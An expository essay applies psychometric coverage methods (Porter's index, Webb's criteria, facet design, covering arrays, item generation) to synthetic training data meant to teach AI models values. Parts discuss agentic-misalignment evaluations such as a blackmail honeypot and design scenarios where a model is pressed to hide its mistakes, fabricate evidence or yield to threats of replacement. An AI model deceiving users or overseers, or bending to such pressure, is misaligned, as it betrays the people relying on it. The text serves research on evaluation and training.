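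Measures of proportion come from research on schools. Martone and Sireci (2009), in *Evaluating Alignment Between Curriculum, Assessment, and Instruction*, review methods for checking whether tests, official curriculum standards and classroom teaching agree. Educational researchers call this agreement "alignment", a usage unrelated to AI alignment. Andrew Porter's index compares two sets of proportions. In its original use, each proportion is the share of a test or curriculum that falls on one topic at one level of mental demand, such as memorising or solving new problems. If *x* and *y* are the two shares for a category, then

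alignment = 1 − ½ Σ|*x* − *y*|

where Σ means adding up over all the categories. This gives the same result as the measure of fit in the previous section.

Suppose a constitution has four clauses with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their shares of the data are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6, so the index is 0.7. This figure doesn't show that the fourth clause has no data. Another dataset, with shares of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, covers every clause and also scores 0.7.

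The index is especially insensitive to gaps in small categories. A dataset that leaves out a clause with a weight of 0.001 can still score 0.999, even if that clause concerns biological weapons. Merging the first and fourth clauses would raise the score to 0.8 and hide the gap completely. The index also does not depend on the size of the dataset, so ten conversations can score as high as ten million.

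Norman Webb's method sets several separate requirements (Martone and Sireci count five dimensions), so a strong result on one is less likely to hide a failure on another. In this method, a "standard" is a broad area of the curriculum, like a section of a constitution, and an "objective" is a specific aim within it, like a clause.

| Webb's criterion | Usual requirement for a test | Counterpart in value training data |
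|---|---|---|
| Categorical concurrence | At least six items for each standard | Enough examples for each section |
| Depth of knowledge | At least half the items are as demanding as the objective they match | Examples about resisting pressure contain real pressure |
| Range of knowledge | At least half the objectives in a standard have an item | Most clauses in a section have examples |
| Balance of representation | An evenness index of at least 0.7 across the objectives that have items | No single clause dominates |
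| Source of challenge | Items are hard because of the intended content | The difficulty lies in the ethical choice |

The depth requirement is particularly useful because a dataset can mention a clause many times without ever making it difficult to follow. But a section could meet Webb's thresholds even if half its clauses had no examples. For example, a section with ten clauses might have ten conversations, two about each of the first five clauses and none about the rest. It has more than six items, half its clauses have examples, and its balance score is a perfect 1 because that calculation leaves out clauses with no items. The threshold of six makes sense for getting a usable score from a test, but there is no reason to think six conversations are enough to shape how a model behaves.

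Experts can also sort items without knowing where the test developer meant them to go. In a study that Martone and Sireci describe, ten experts assigned questions from a national science test to content areas, and a question passed if at least seven of them chose its official area. This method would suit synthetic data well, because readers may find that a scenario a model wrote to illustrate honesty is about politeness instead.

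### Can the theory apply to training data?

The argument for applying these ideas to training data has four premises:

1. A developer trains on a limited set of examples and expects good behaviour across a much larger domain, much as an examiner uses forty questions to draw a conclusion about thousands.
2. That expectation is less secure for parts of the domain that the examples leave out.
3. Nobody can find the missing parts by studying only the examples, so someone has to describe the domain independently.
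4. The methods for describing a domain and sorting items into it work equally well for items that test and items that teach.

If these premises are true, relevance and representativeness are sensible standards for training data. The fourth premise has a precedent in education. Porter, Smithson and colleagues (2007) describe how researchers extended Porter's index from tests and standards to textbooks and classroom instruction. Textbooks are meant to change what pupils know, just as training data is meant to change what a model does, and researchers could still sort textbook content into the same categories as test content.

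The main objection is that a training example changes behaviour, whereas a test item only samples it. An examiner who has asked too many questions about one topic can give them less weight afterwards, but a developer who has trained on too many refusals has already made the model more likely to refuse. A single example can also affect behaviour in many situations, so behaviour may improve in some that the data doesn't cover, as it did when Kutasov and colleagues added unused tool definitions to chats.

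The objection seriously weakens the case for matching the data to the weights. The developer from the earlier example puts 90% of the weight on talk and 10% on tool use, and has room for 1,000 conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that *n* examples of one kind of situation reduce the misbehaviour rate there to 10/*n*, capped at 100%, and that examples of one kind have no effect on behaviour in the other.

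| Examples (talk / tool use) | Misbehaviour in talk | Misbehaviour in tool use | Weighted average | Porter's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 1.1% | 10% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 1,000 / 0 | 1.0% | 100% | 10.9% | 0.90 |
| 750 / 250 | 1.3% | 4% | 1.6% | 0.85 |
| 500 / 500 | 2.0% | 2% | 2.0% | 0.60 |

The dataset that matches the weights exactly does no better than an even split. The best possible division, 750 to 250, scores only 0.85. The dataset with no tool use has the second-highest index but does by far the worst. This happens because early examples of each kind help much more than later ones, so moving some examples from the common situation to the rare one improves the dataset.

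The result also depends heavily on how far training carries over from one situation to another. If each talk example taught a tenth as much about tool use as a real tool-use example, the average for the talk-only dataset would fall from 10.9% to 1.9%. Real models won't follow this formula, and how far their training carries over has to be measured experimentally. But the example still shows that a developer shouldn't treat a high alignment index as the goal.

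The objection therefore refutes strict proportionality. It also weakens the second premise, since an omission does no harm if the model learns the right behaviour from other examples. It does not affect the third premise, because developers can check whether behaviour has carried over to a situation only if they have thought of that situation. An empty category is then a reason to test the model on situations of that kind, and to add data if it behaves badly.

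Relevance still matters for training data, but reviewers should be slower to discard items that look irrelevant than they would be with a test. An off-topic test question only adds noise, whereas an off-topic training document might help, which is why Anthropic deliberately includes fiction in its collections. Reviewers need an experiment to find out whether a document teaches a clause, because reading it only shows them whether it is about the clause.

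The requirement to name a purpose and the advice to repeat the check when circumstances change both apply to synthetic value training data largely as they are. Messick also demands evidence about process, to show that people who answer a question correctly used the skill it was meant to test. A developer similarly needs to know whether a model learned the intended reason for a response, because several motives can fit the same answers, as in Li and colleagues' example of the assistant that prefers cream cheese.

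Training data has one advantage over tests, which is that the developer decides how important each clause is and doesn't have to measure it. Haynes and colleagues note that proving a questionnaire representative would require independent measurements of how much each part contributes to the construct, such as how much of depression is bodily symptoms and how much is thoughts. The developer still has to find out empirically how much data each clause needs, which is difficult.

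### Models as judges, and how often anyone checks

Language models can rate far more items than any panel of experts could. Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco (2025), in *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity*, compared models with ten graduate psychology students on two questionnaires that measure the same five broad personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The Big Five Questionnaire describes behaviour, and the Big Five Inventory uses short descriptions such as "talkative". The students rated how essential each item was to each trait, and the researchers checked whether the trait with the most support matched the test's official key.

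The models were sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers calculated each item's average similarity to the other items of each trait, then assigned the item to the trait with the highest average.

| Judge | Items about behaviour | Short descriptive items |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 82% | 72% |
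| General English model | 70% | 80% |
| Best specialised model for each questionnaire | 80% | 97.5% |

The students' average for behaviour across the five traits is 84%. Milano and colleagues suggest that people use their life experience to interpret behaviour, while models are better at relations between words. No single model was best at both tasks. The one that scored 97.5% on the short items scored only 72% on behaviour. Its developers had trained it on data from more than a million responses to personality questionnaires.

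The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the method uses the official key for every item except the one it is classifying. The encoders are also much simpler than the chat models that now write and review training data, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models can do. More importantly, the task was to sort existing items into five known traits. If a questionnaire had left out an important part of conscientiousness, a model could still have sorted every item correctly. This kind of judging can therefore check whether items are relevant to a trait, but not whether they cover all of it.

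The same limit applies when a fresh instance of Claude compares each of Anthropic's documents with the constitution. A developer could also ask a model which situations a whole dataset lacks. But a model that didn't think of a situation when writing the data may miss it again when reviewing, so the developer would be wise to use a different model or include people who work in the field.

Few researchers in psychology or AI check content validity thoroughly. Haynes and colleagues looked at 19 articles from the early 1990s that introduced new questionnaires or rating scales. The developers had drawn on the people the test was for in 14 cases, but had consulted experts to produce the items in only four. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Large language model psychometrics* that researchers who apply psychological tests to language models rarely evaluate the content validity of items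 that they or their models have written.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. About 53% of the benchmark articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Roughly 39% relied at least partly on convenience sampling (using whatever items were easy to get), and only 17% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks. Convenient items can reflect choices made for their original purpose. For instance, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators contain numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it handles larger numbers.

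## Facet design: writing down how situations differ

Porter's index and Webb's criteria both compare a dataset with an existing list of categories. Facet design helps researchers write that list. The sociologist Louis Guttman developed the method in the mid-twentieth century. As Brown and Campbell (2010) explain in *Facet meta-theory*, his early research was on building scales, and the problem of defining their content troubled him. He became convinced that researchers should define what they are studying before collecting data.

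### The mapping sentence

Guttman thought of the questions in a questionnaire as a sample from a universe of content, meaning every question someone could ask on the subject. A facet is one way these questions differ, and it has a fixed list of possible values. A mapping sentence is an ordinary sentence with a slot for each facet, and each way of filling the slots defines one kind of question.

Levy (1976), in *Use of the Mapping Sentence for Coordinating Theory and Research*, applied this to two surveys from 1971, one American and one Israeli. Both measured how satisfied people were with parts of their lives, but the questions were worded differently and covered partly different topics. Levy wrote a single sentence that fits every question in both. Slightly simplified, it describes a person's satisfaction with either the state of their activities or their resources for those activities,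 in one of eight areas: education, economics, residence, spare time, family, health, work, or life in general. Combining the two options with the eight areas gives 16 kinds of question.

Neither questionnaire could have contained all 16 kinds, because the American one had 15 questions of this sort and the Israeli one had 10, but someone reading either list would have had little reason to notice. The American list looks thorough, with separate questions about the respondent's city, neighbourhood and housing. The gaps become obvious only when someone writes down the 16 kinds and checks the list for each one.

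A full mapping sentence also has a slot for the respondents and a range for their answers, here from very positive to very negative. In value training data, the model takes the place of the respondent, and the range runs from good conduct to bad. To write down the range, a designer has to decide what counts as bad conduct before generating any scenarios.

Facet theory also includes a way to check whether the facets are useful. If a facet matters, questions that share a value on it should get similar answers. In the American survey, satisfaction with the amount of one's education correlated 0.54 with satisfaction with its usefulness, but only 0.18 with satisfaction with one's health. Levy then plotted the questions so that strongly correlated ones lay close together. Questions about the state of people's activities fell in the middle, and those about resources formed an outer ring. Questions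 about different areas of life lay in different directions from the middle, in the same order in both countries.

### Facets of human values

Guttman and Levy applied the method to values in 1974. *Values of veteran Israelis and new immigrants from the former Soviet Union* (Levy and Elizur, 2006) restates their definition: a question is about values if it asks how important a goal is, with answers running from "very important that it should exist" to "very important that it should not". Three facets divide these questions by whether the goal is a situation or a way of behaving, whether it is a matter of thought, feeling or action, and whether it is important in itself or as a means to something else. This gives 12 kinds of question for any area of life. The last facet separates someone who values honesty for its own sake from someone who values it because honest shops keep their customers,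 a distinction a developer would probably want in the training data too.

*Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (Schwartz and Bilsky, 1987) uses different facets, classifying values by whether they are ends or means, whether they serve the individual or the group, and which of eight motives they express, such as security, achievement or enjoyment. Schwartz and Bilsky asked 455 Israelis and 331 Germans to rate 36 values. When they plotted the ratings, the values fell into regions that matched all three facets in both countries. A facet that passes such a test may still have an incomplete list of categories. Schwartz and Bilsky noted that a universal scheme might need more motives, and Schwartz's later theory has ten basic values.

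Psychologists also use the word "facet" in two other ways. In personality inventories, a facet is a narrow trait within a broad one, such as assertiveness within extraversion. In generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, facets are conditions of measurement, such as who marked an essay or on which day, and researchers estimate how much each condition adds to the error in the scores. Guttman's facets describe the content of the items, and any value of one facet can in principle combine with any value of another.

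### Honesty under pressure in five facets

Suppose a developer wants a model to stay honest when someone would prefer it not to. A mapping sentence for this could read: when *a user* makes *a request* of the model, which has *certain tools*, and a false belief could lead to *certain harm*, under *some degree of oversight*, the model's conduct ranges from fully honest to deliberately deceptive. Each facet has four values:

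| User | Request | Tools | Stakes | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | Leave out an unwelcome fact | None | Wasted time | Nobody checks |
| Employee | Overstate its confidence | File search | Lost money | Another model checks |
| Senior manager | Hide its own mistake | Email | A lost job | A person samples the logs later |
| Another AI model | Invent evidence | Editing records | An injury | A person approves every reply and action |

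There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to fill the slots. The five facets form ten pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 160 pairs of values in total. Each scenario contains ten of these pairs, which means that at least 16 scenarios are needed to include them all. An orthogonal array, a table in which every pair of values occurs equally often, does it in exactly 16:

| | User | Request | Tools | Stakes | Oversight |
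|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public | Leave out fact | None | Time | Nobody |
| 2 | Public | Overstate | Search | Job | Person approves |
| 3 | Public | Hide mistake | Email | Injury | Model |
| 4 | Public | Invent | Records | Money | Person samples |
| 5 | Employee | Leave out fact | Search | Money | Model |
| 6 | Employee | Overstate | None | Injury | Person samples |
| 7 | Employee | Hide mistake | Records | Job | Nobody |
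| 8 | Employee | Invent | Email | Time | Person approves |
| 9 | Manager | Leave out fact | Email | Job | Person samples |
| 10 | Manager | Overstate | Records | Time | Model |
| 11 | Manager | Hide mistake | None | Money | Person approves |
| 12 | Manager | Invent | Search | Injury | Nobody |
| 13 | AI model | Leave out fact | Records | Injury | Person approves |
| 14 | AI model | Overstate | Email | Money | Nobody |
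| 15 | AI model | Hide mistake | Search | Time | Person samples |
| 16 | AI model | Invent | None | Job | Model |

Scenario 3, in which a member of the public asks a model to hide its own mistake, seems odd but could plausibly happen. An assistant might send a patient a reminder with the wrong dose, and the patient, who likes the assistant, might ask it not to mention the error when it emails the clinic, where another model screens incoming mail. This is a good test of honesty, and a writer who started from typical users and requests would probably not have thought of it. Automated item generation handles the separate job of turning each row into text.

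### What the 16 scenarios miss

The array covers every pair but few of the larger combinations:

| Combinations of | Total | Covered by the 16 | Scenarios needed to cover all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | 160 | 160 (100%) | 16 |
| Three values | 640 | 160 (25%) | 64 |
| Four values | 1,280 | 80 (6%) | 256 |
| Five values | 1,024 | 16 (1.6%) | 1,024 |

One of the missing triples is a model that can edit records, with nobody checking, where someone could be injured. The array contains each pair from this triple. The model edits records unchecked in scenario 7, but only a job is at stake. It works unchecked where someone could be injured in scenario 12, but can only search files. In scenario 13 it edits records and someone could be injured, but a person approves every action. So the data lacks what may be the most dangerous combination in the design, even though it covers every pair.

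The array also creates its own patterns, because any two values in a scenario determine the other three. For example, in every scenario where a manager asks the model to overstate its confidence, the model can edit records and another model checks its work. Generating hundreds of conversations from each row would repeat these patterns hundreds of times.

For a design this small, using all 1,024 combinations would be better. Suppose the developer can generate 10,240 conversations. If they generate 640 for each row of the array, every pair appears 640 times, but three quarters of the triples never appear. If they instead generate ten for each of the 1,024 combinations, every pair appears just as often and every triple appears 160 times.

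Ten facets of four values each give 1,048,576 combinations, too many for most datasets to cover, but only 720 pairs and 7,680 triples. If a developer chose all the values at random for 10,000 conversations, each triple would appear about 156 times on average. Arrays are therefore most useful for small sets, such as scenarios that experts will read or the first draft of an evaluation. In a large dataset, independent random choices work nearly as well, as long as software makes them. A language model filling in the slots will tend to pick values that usually go together.

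### Coverage of combinations

Software testers have a similar problem, because a program may have dozens of parameters and fail only when certain values occur together. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. NIST studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two parameters caused most software failures, and that all or nearly all failures involved at most six. In a NASA database application, 67% of failures each depended on a single parameter value, and testing all pairs of values would have caught 93%.

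Testers therefore use covering arrays. A covering array includes every combination of a chosen number of facet values at least once, whereas an orthogonal array includes each combination the same number of times (NIST, 2019). An orthogonal array doesn't exist for every design, but a covering array always does, and it never needs more scenarios than an orthogonal array. If the honesty design had a sixth facet with four values, an orthogonal array would need 32 scenarios and a covering array only about 20.

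The finding about failures concerns ordinary software, so a developer can't assume that two or three facets are enough to explain why a language model misbehaves. A combination may also need to appear more often in training than in testing. One test can reveal a bug, but Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Virginia Tech and NIST point out that a model learns from repetition, so a single appearance may have no effect on its behaviour. They therefore measure how often each combination occurs. In a pilot study on one public dataset, using older machine learning methods, they found that uneven frequencies could improve or reduce performance, and that adding more data did not always fix the problem.

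Researchers have used two measures of combinatorial coverage on machine learning datasets. One is the share of all possible combinations of a given size that appear in the dataset, so the honesty array scores 100% for pairs and 25% for triples. The other is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) shows why combinations matter with the example of a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to detect snow. The training images lacked combinations such as huskies in snow, and adding more huskies on grass would not have filled that gap.

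Comparing what datasets cover can also explain results that their size doesn't. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues describe two sets of satellite images used to train models to spot aircraft, one with 21,151 images from southern California and the other with 10,849 from northern California. A model trained on the southern set lost accuracy on the northern one, but a model trained on the northern set did just as well on the southern one. According to Lanus, Lee and Freeman, the northern images included 98% of the combinations in the southern set, while the southern images included only 88% of those in the northern set. The model trained on the set with better coverage of the other therefore transferred better, as expected, although one pair of datasets is weak evidence for a general rule.

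An earlier paper with the same title as theirs, by Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), provides a more detailed test. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated copies. They described each image by four factors: which digit it was, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dense the writing was, and where the image fell on a map made by a second neural network. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the classifier got 49% of images right when every pair of factor values had appeared in training, but only 18% when at least one pair was new. Checking for new pairs therefore helped predict which images would be difficult.

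A single coverage score for the whole dataset was much less useful. At every angle, between 5% and 10% of the pairs in the rotated images were missing from the training data, even as accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues report a score that rises steadily as accuracy falls, but it measures the reverse, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images. A developer would therefore learn more from a list of the missing combinations than from a percentage.

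Adding the missing examples didn't always help either. When Cody and colleagues trained the classifier further on only images with new pairs, its accuracy on rotated digits did not improve. Mixing in images from the wider regions around those pairs worked better. For value training data, the equivalent would be adding ordinary scenarios around a missing combination as well as the extreme ones within it.

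### How a category tree hides missing combinations

A language model that plans a varied dataset usually writes a tree of categories and subcategories, as Claude does when it generates Anthropic's documents. One subtype, the sceptical French podcast, combines a language, a format and an attitude. Nothing in the tree prompts anyone to check whether the collection also has sceptical academic papers or enthusiastic French short stories. The "difficult advice" process has the same structure, because Claude invents new types of prompt for each principle, and a type invented for one may never be tried with another.

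To see how much a tree can hide, suppose a model builds 16 honesty scenarios by giving each of the four users all four requests. It then fills in the other facets with whatever seems typical of the user:

- Members of the public chat without tools, have only their time to lose, and nobody checks.
- Employees have the model search files, with money at stake, and a person samples the logs.
- Managers have it send email, with jobs at stake, and a person approves every message.
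- Other AI models have it edit records, where an error could injure someone, and another model checks.

This tree contains only 88 of the 160 pairs, even though every branch is full. It has all 64 pairs that involve a request but only 24 of the other 96. For example, the model never edits records for a human and never works unchecked when anything more than time is at stake. It might learn to be careful with records only when another AI gives the instructions. Counting users, tools or stakes separately would not reveal the problem, because each of the 20 facet values appears four times, exactly as in the orthogonal array.

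Trees avoid many absurd combinations and allow details that make sense in only one branch, such as the host of a podcast. A developer can get the benefits of both trees and facets by having software choose a value for each facet, then letting a language model branch out within each combination to invent the people, the setting and the events.

### Adding unused tools to ordinary chats

The experiment in which Kutasov and colleagues added unused tools to chat environments comes close to testing the effect of new facets. They took the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, after some supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with reinforcement learning on several mixtures of environments. Some mixtures included augmented environments, to which they had added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. For example, a prompt might describe circumstances in which it would supposedly be acceptable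 to help with a harmful request.

The augmented environments still differed greatly from the blackmail test, because a human was always talking to the model and it never had to act on its own. But mixing them in made the model improve faster on the honeypot evaluations. Kutasov and colleagues call the improvement "small but significant" when they describe the experiment, but their introduction says the augmented environments "substantially reduced" agentic misalignment. They plot the result over the course of training and give no number for the difference. Faster improvement also doesn't necessarily mean that the model ends up better behaved.

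The original environments varied the topic but held two other facets almost constant. The experiment varied those two without changing the requests, so new topics cannot explain the improvement. This is good evidence that varied topics had not made up for the lack of variety in the other two facets. It also suggests that a new facet value can help even when it imitates the target situation poorly, since the modified environments only listed tools, while the blackmail test required the model to use them.

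The experiment doesn't show which facet helped. A crossed version would compare four mixtures: the original environments, those environments with tools added, with new system prompts, and with both. This would also show whether tools and system prompts help more together than separately. Some of the improvement may have come from harder examples rather than wider coverage, because a new system prompt that gives the model an excuse to help makes the request harder to refuse.

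### Absurd combinations and missing facets

A common objection to crossed designs is that many combinations make no sense. Critics of coverage measures for neural networks have similarly argued that most combinations of inputs never occur naturally. Cody and colleagues responded by comparing real datasets with each other, which keeps impossible combinations out of the calculation. A developer of value training data can only partly do this, because records of real use don't cover future deployments.

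Absurd scenarios can harm the training data. In its instructions for rewriting prompts, Anthropic criticizes system prompts that claim the model has abilities it can see it lacks. The model usually responds by rejecting the premise, so the example teaches it little about the intended value. A facet design will produce such prompts whenever it combines contradictory facet values, such as a request that depends on searching a database and a model with no tools.

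Deleting the bad rows creates new gaps. In the honesty array, each row contains ten pairs that occur nowhere else, so deleting scenario 13 would lose all ten. Software testers instead tell their tools which combinations are impossible, and the tools build an array that covers everything else. A developer can do the same, but should exclude only contradictions. A merely unusual combination, like the patient protecting the assistant, can stay with a low weight.

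Different designers might choose different facets, and experiments can settle some of these disagreements. Lanus, Lee and Freeman tested which features of satellite images mattered by leaving images with particular values of those features out of the training data. The type of landscape and the time of day had significant effects on how well models spotted aircraft, but the maximum camera angle did not. A developer could similarly leave out every scenario in which another AI gives the instructions, train on the rest, and test the model on what was left out. If the model behaves just as well there, the training data may need few scenarios of that kind.

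Such experiments can't find a facet that nobody has listed. The honesty design could reach 100% coverage by including all 1,024 combinations and still consist entirely of single messages in English, with no one ever repeating a request. A developer can reduce this risk by having software randomly vary the language, the length of the conversation and any other feature that is easy to change, even if nobody expects it to matter, though someone still has to think of each feature.

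The study of rotated digits shows how much a missing facet can matter. The angle of rotation was not one of the four factors, and only one of them, the position on the second network's map, depended on it. In early experiments without the position factor, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error. Even with it, the classifier correctly identified only 21% of the images turned by 90 degrees whose pairs had all appeared in training.

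## Automated item generation: producing many scenarios from one model

Facet design gives a developer a list of combinations, but someone still has to turn each one into a scenario with people, a setting and a problem. Test developers have the same bottleneck. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) cites estimates that a 40-question adaptive computer exam offered twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At $1,500 to $2,500 per question, writing 2,000 of them costs $3 million to $5 million. According to Lai (2013), about 40% of expert-written questions fail when tried out. Automated item generation cuts the cost by having experts write templates that a computer fills in.

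### From item forms to item models

Wells Hively and colleagues proposed an early version of automated item generation in 1968. Each of their "item forms" had fixed text for a mathematics problem, variable parts, and rules for replacing those parts. One form could generate an unlimited number of problems.

Bormuth's *On the theory of achievement test items* (1970) proposed rules for turning textbook sentences into questions, so that the questions would depend on the textbook and not on who wrote the questions. For example, a sentence about dentists polishing with tin oxide becomes "What is used as a polishing agent in dentistry?" *Algorithms for Developing Test Questions from Sentences in Instructional Materials* (Roid, Haladyna and Finn, 1980) tested rules of this kind on a passage about insects. Four writers converted the same 20 sentences, and 273 students answered the questions before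 and after reading the passage. The questions from different writers did not differ significantly in difficulty. But questions built on the passage's recurring nouns were poor, mostly because those nouns appeared in vague introductory sentences.

Haladyna (1990), in *Advances in Item Design*, credits these theories with helping test developers cover a whole subject, but says the rules were too laborious for wide use. He recommends a simpler tool, the item shell. A writer takes a question that has worked well, such as one about the annual interest on a $10,000 car loan at 8.5%, removes the amount and the rate, and puts in new ones.

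A writer fills in a shell by hand, one question at a time. An item model also lists every permitted value for each blank, so software can produce all the combinations. The expert then designs families of questions instead of writing each question individually.

### Building and filling an item model

Gierl and Lai's main example comes from a medical licensing exam. The original question describes a man with a lump in his groin and asks what the doctor should do next.

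1. Two physicians who write exam questions explain how they would solve it. Their account becomes a chart of four types of hernia and the signs of each.
2. The test developer replaces parts of the question with slots for the patient's age and sex, the location of the lump, the pain, when it began, the examination findings and the blood results.
3. The developer lists the values for each slot and adds constraints. For example, a trapped hernia without symptoms must have begun months or years ago.
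4. Software runs through every combination that the constraints allow.

This model generated 256 questions, which matches the number of combinations of 8 ages, 2 sexes, 4 locations and 4 types of hernia. The other slots don't increase the total because the type of hernia determines them.

Gierl and Lai then added a second layer, with alternative phrasings for the patient's description, the findings and the question itself. The new model generated 16,384 questions, 64 times as many as the first. Gierl and Lai took 100 questions from each model and measured how many words each pair shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.74 for the first model and 0.53 for the second. The wording in the second set is more varied, but the questions still cover only four types of hernia.

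### Radicals and incidentals

Item writers call a feature of a question a radical if changing it makes the question harder or easier, and an incidental if changing it alters only the surface. *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) illustrates this with a problem in which pupils work out the side length of a square lawn from its total price and its price per square metre. The prices are incidentals, but the lawn's shape is a radical because a circular lawn requires a different formula.

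These labels are predictions and can be wrong. In one of Lai's examples, a worker pays a percentage of her wages in tax. The percentage is a radical if pupils find 20% easier to work with than 7%, even though it looks incidental.

For value training data, the idea of a radical has to be split in two. Some features change which response is right, while others only make the right response harder to give. Suppose a developer starts with a scenario in which an assistant has to choose between its instructions and a customer's safety:

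*An assistant answers messages for a letting agency in [city]. The agency has told it to [instruction] and has added [pressure]. A tenant called [name] writes a [style] message asking whether anything is wrong with the flat. The repair log shows [fault], and the duty manager is [availability].*

| Slot | Values | Type |
|---|---|---|
| City | 10 cities | Incidental |
| Name | 20 names | Incidental |
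| Style | Formal, chatty, terse, angry, misspelled | Incidental, if the model has good values |
| Fault | Dripping tap, broken heating, carbon monoxide leak | Radical: changes the right response |
| Instruction | Refer questions about repairs to the office; say there are no faults | Radical: changes the right response |
| Availability | In the office, unreachable until Monday | Radical: changes the right response |
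| Pressure | Nothing; a threat to replace the assistant if it disobeys | Radical: makes the right response harder |

If the tap is dripping and the agency has given the first instruction, the assistant can simply refer the tenant to the office. If there is a carbon monoxide leak, it should tell the tenant to get out and call the gas emergency service, whatever the agency wants. If the agency has told it to deny all faults, it should refuse to lie, even about the tap. The threat of replacement shouldn't affect any of these responses, so one could describe the purpose of the training as turning pressure from a radical into an incidental.

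Expert review is much easier because the model's 24,000 scenarios, too many for any panel to read, contain only 24 combinations of radicals. In an exam, software can often work out the correct answer from the values in the slots. Here, a panel could agree on the intended conduct for each combination, and a language model could write the individual responses to match.

Developers vary incidentals to teach the model to ignore them, whereas examiners vary them mostly to stop candidates from memorising questions. If the assistant warns polite tenants more readily than angry ones, the tenant's tone is affecting its conduct when it shouldn't, and the data needs more variation in tone.

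### Weak and strong theory

Test developers can use "weak theory" or "strong theory" to identify which features are radicals. With weak theory, experts start from a good question and rely on experience. With strong theory, they use a scientific account of how people solve the problem to predict the effect of each feature. Strong theory is better where it exists, because the software can produce questions of known difficulty without trying each one on people. But it exists mainly for narrow tasks such as mentally rotating a shape. Lai describes one project in which eight trained writers used weak theory to build models that generated 64,280 questions across science, mathematics and language arts. Another project used strong theory to generate 10,278 questions, all from two areas of mathematics.

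Designers of value training data have only weak theory to guide them. The labels in the table above are educated guesses, and I know of no theory that predicts how much more often a model will lie if someone threatens to replace it. The experiments with unused tools and different names for the AI suggest that certain features matter, but they fall far short of a general theory. Anyone who builds an item model for values should therefore expect to test it.

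### What language models changed

Templates work better for arithmetic questions than for personality tests, which may need believable social situations. A situational judgement test, for instance, describes a situation and asks what you would do. In one item, two colleagues start laughing and whispering while you are giving a presentation. Answering that you would lose your train of thought counts towards self-consciousness, but answering that you would carry on does not. Language models can write such items from a description of the trait and a few examples.

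*Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well this works. The 2026 journal version reports three studies. In the first, GPT-4 wrote items about self-consciousness from three prompts. The first prompt gave only instructions, examples and a format. The second added a definition of the trait, detailed requirements, step-by-step reasoning and an expert persona, and the third refined the second. Seven doctoral students in psychology rated whether each situation was necessary for measuring the trait. The average content validity ratio was 0.14 for the first prompt, 0.67 for the second and 0.76 for the third, and the pass mark was 0.70. Each prompt produced only seven items, but the difference between the first and third was statistically significant.

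Items written by human experts scored only 0.22, which mostly reflects a cultural mismatch rather than GPT-4's skill at writing items. The human items were German, and Chinese raters judged a translation. They unanimously rejected an item about giving an impromptu birthday speech because its options included declining, which has much worse social consequences in China. The ten human items that passed a screen for cultural fit and quality averaged 0.63. Developers of value training data should expect the same problem, since a response that is tactful in one country can be rude in another.

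The second study used ChatGPT-5 to write 200 items about five traits in five separate rounds. The average was 0.71, and quality did not vary significantly between rounds. In the third, 443 people answered 40 unedited GPT-4 items, eight for each trait:

| Trait | Agreement among items | Stability after two weeks | Correlation with an established questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
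| Gregariousness | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Openness to ideas | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Self-discipline | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Compliance | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The items for each trait agreed with each other at least as well as those in the human-written test, which had 22 items per trait. But the compliance items did not clearly measure compliance, because they correlated slightly more strongly (0.39) with the questionnaire's scores for gregariousness and openness than with its score for compliance.

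Expert ratings only partly predicted these problems. In the second study, raters gave ChatGPT-5's compliance items the lowest marks and its openness items the highest, but openness was the least stable trait when GPT-4 wrote the items. Li and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by another team, in which several language models wrote weaker items for honesty and humility, and for agreeableness, than for extraversion. This is discouraging for value training, because honesty and agreeableness are closer than extraversion to what developers want to teach.

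Laverghetta, Luchini and colleagues (2024), in *The creative psychometric item generator*, automated both writing and improving test items. Each item describes an everyday problem that calls for a creative solution. GPT-3.5 made 50 lists, each with three names, a place and an activity, and other models wrote a scenario from each list. Filters removed scenarios that were hard to read or contained phrases such as "is torn between", which can steer people towards particular solutions. Language models then answered the scenarios, another model scored the answers for originality, and the four best scenarios served as examples for the next round.

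After five rounds the answers were consistently more original, and human annotators judged more of the scenarios to be suitably complex. Difficulty hardly changed. No human test-takers answered the items, and the scoring model's ratings correlated at only 0.41 with human ratings of unfamiliar problems. Choosing the highest-scoring scenarios each time also produced many near-duplicates, so Laverghetta and colleagues added a second selection method that limited similarity.

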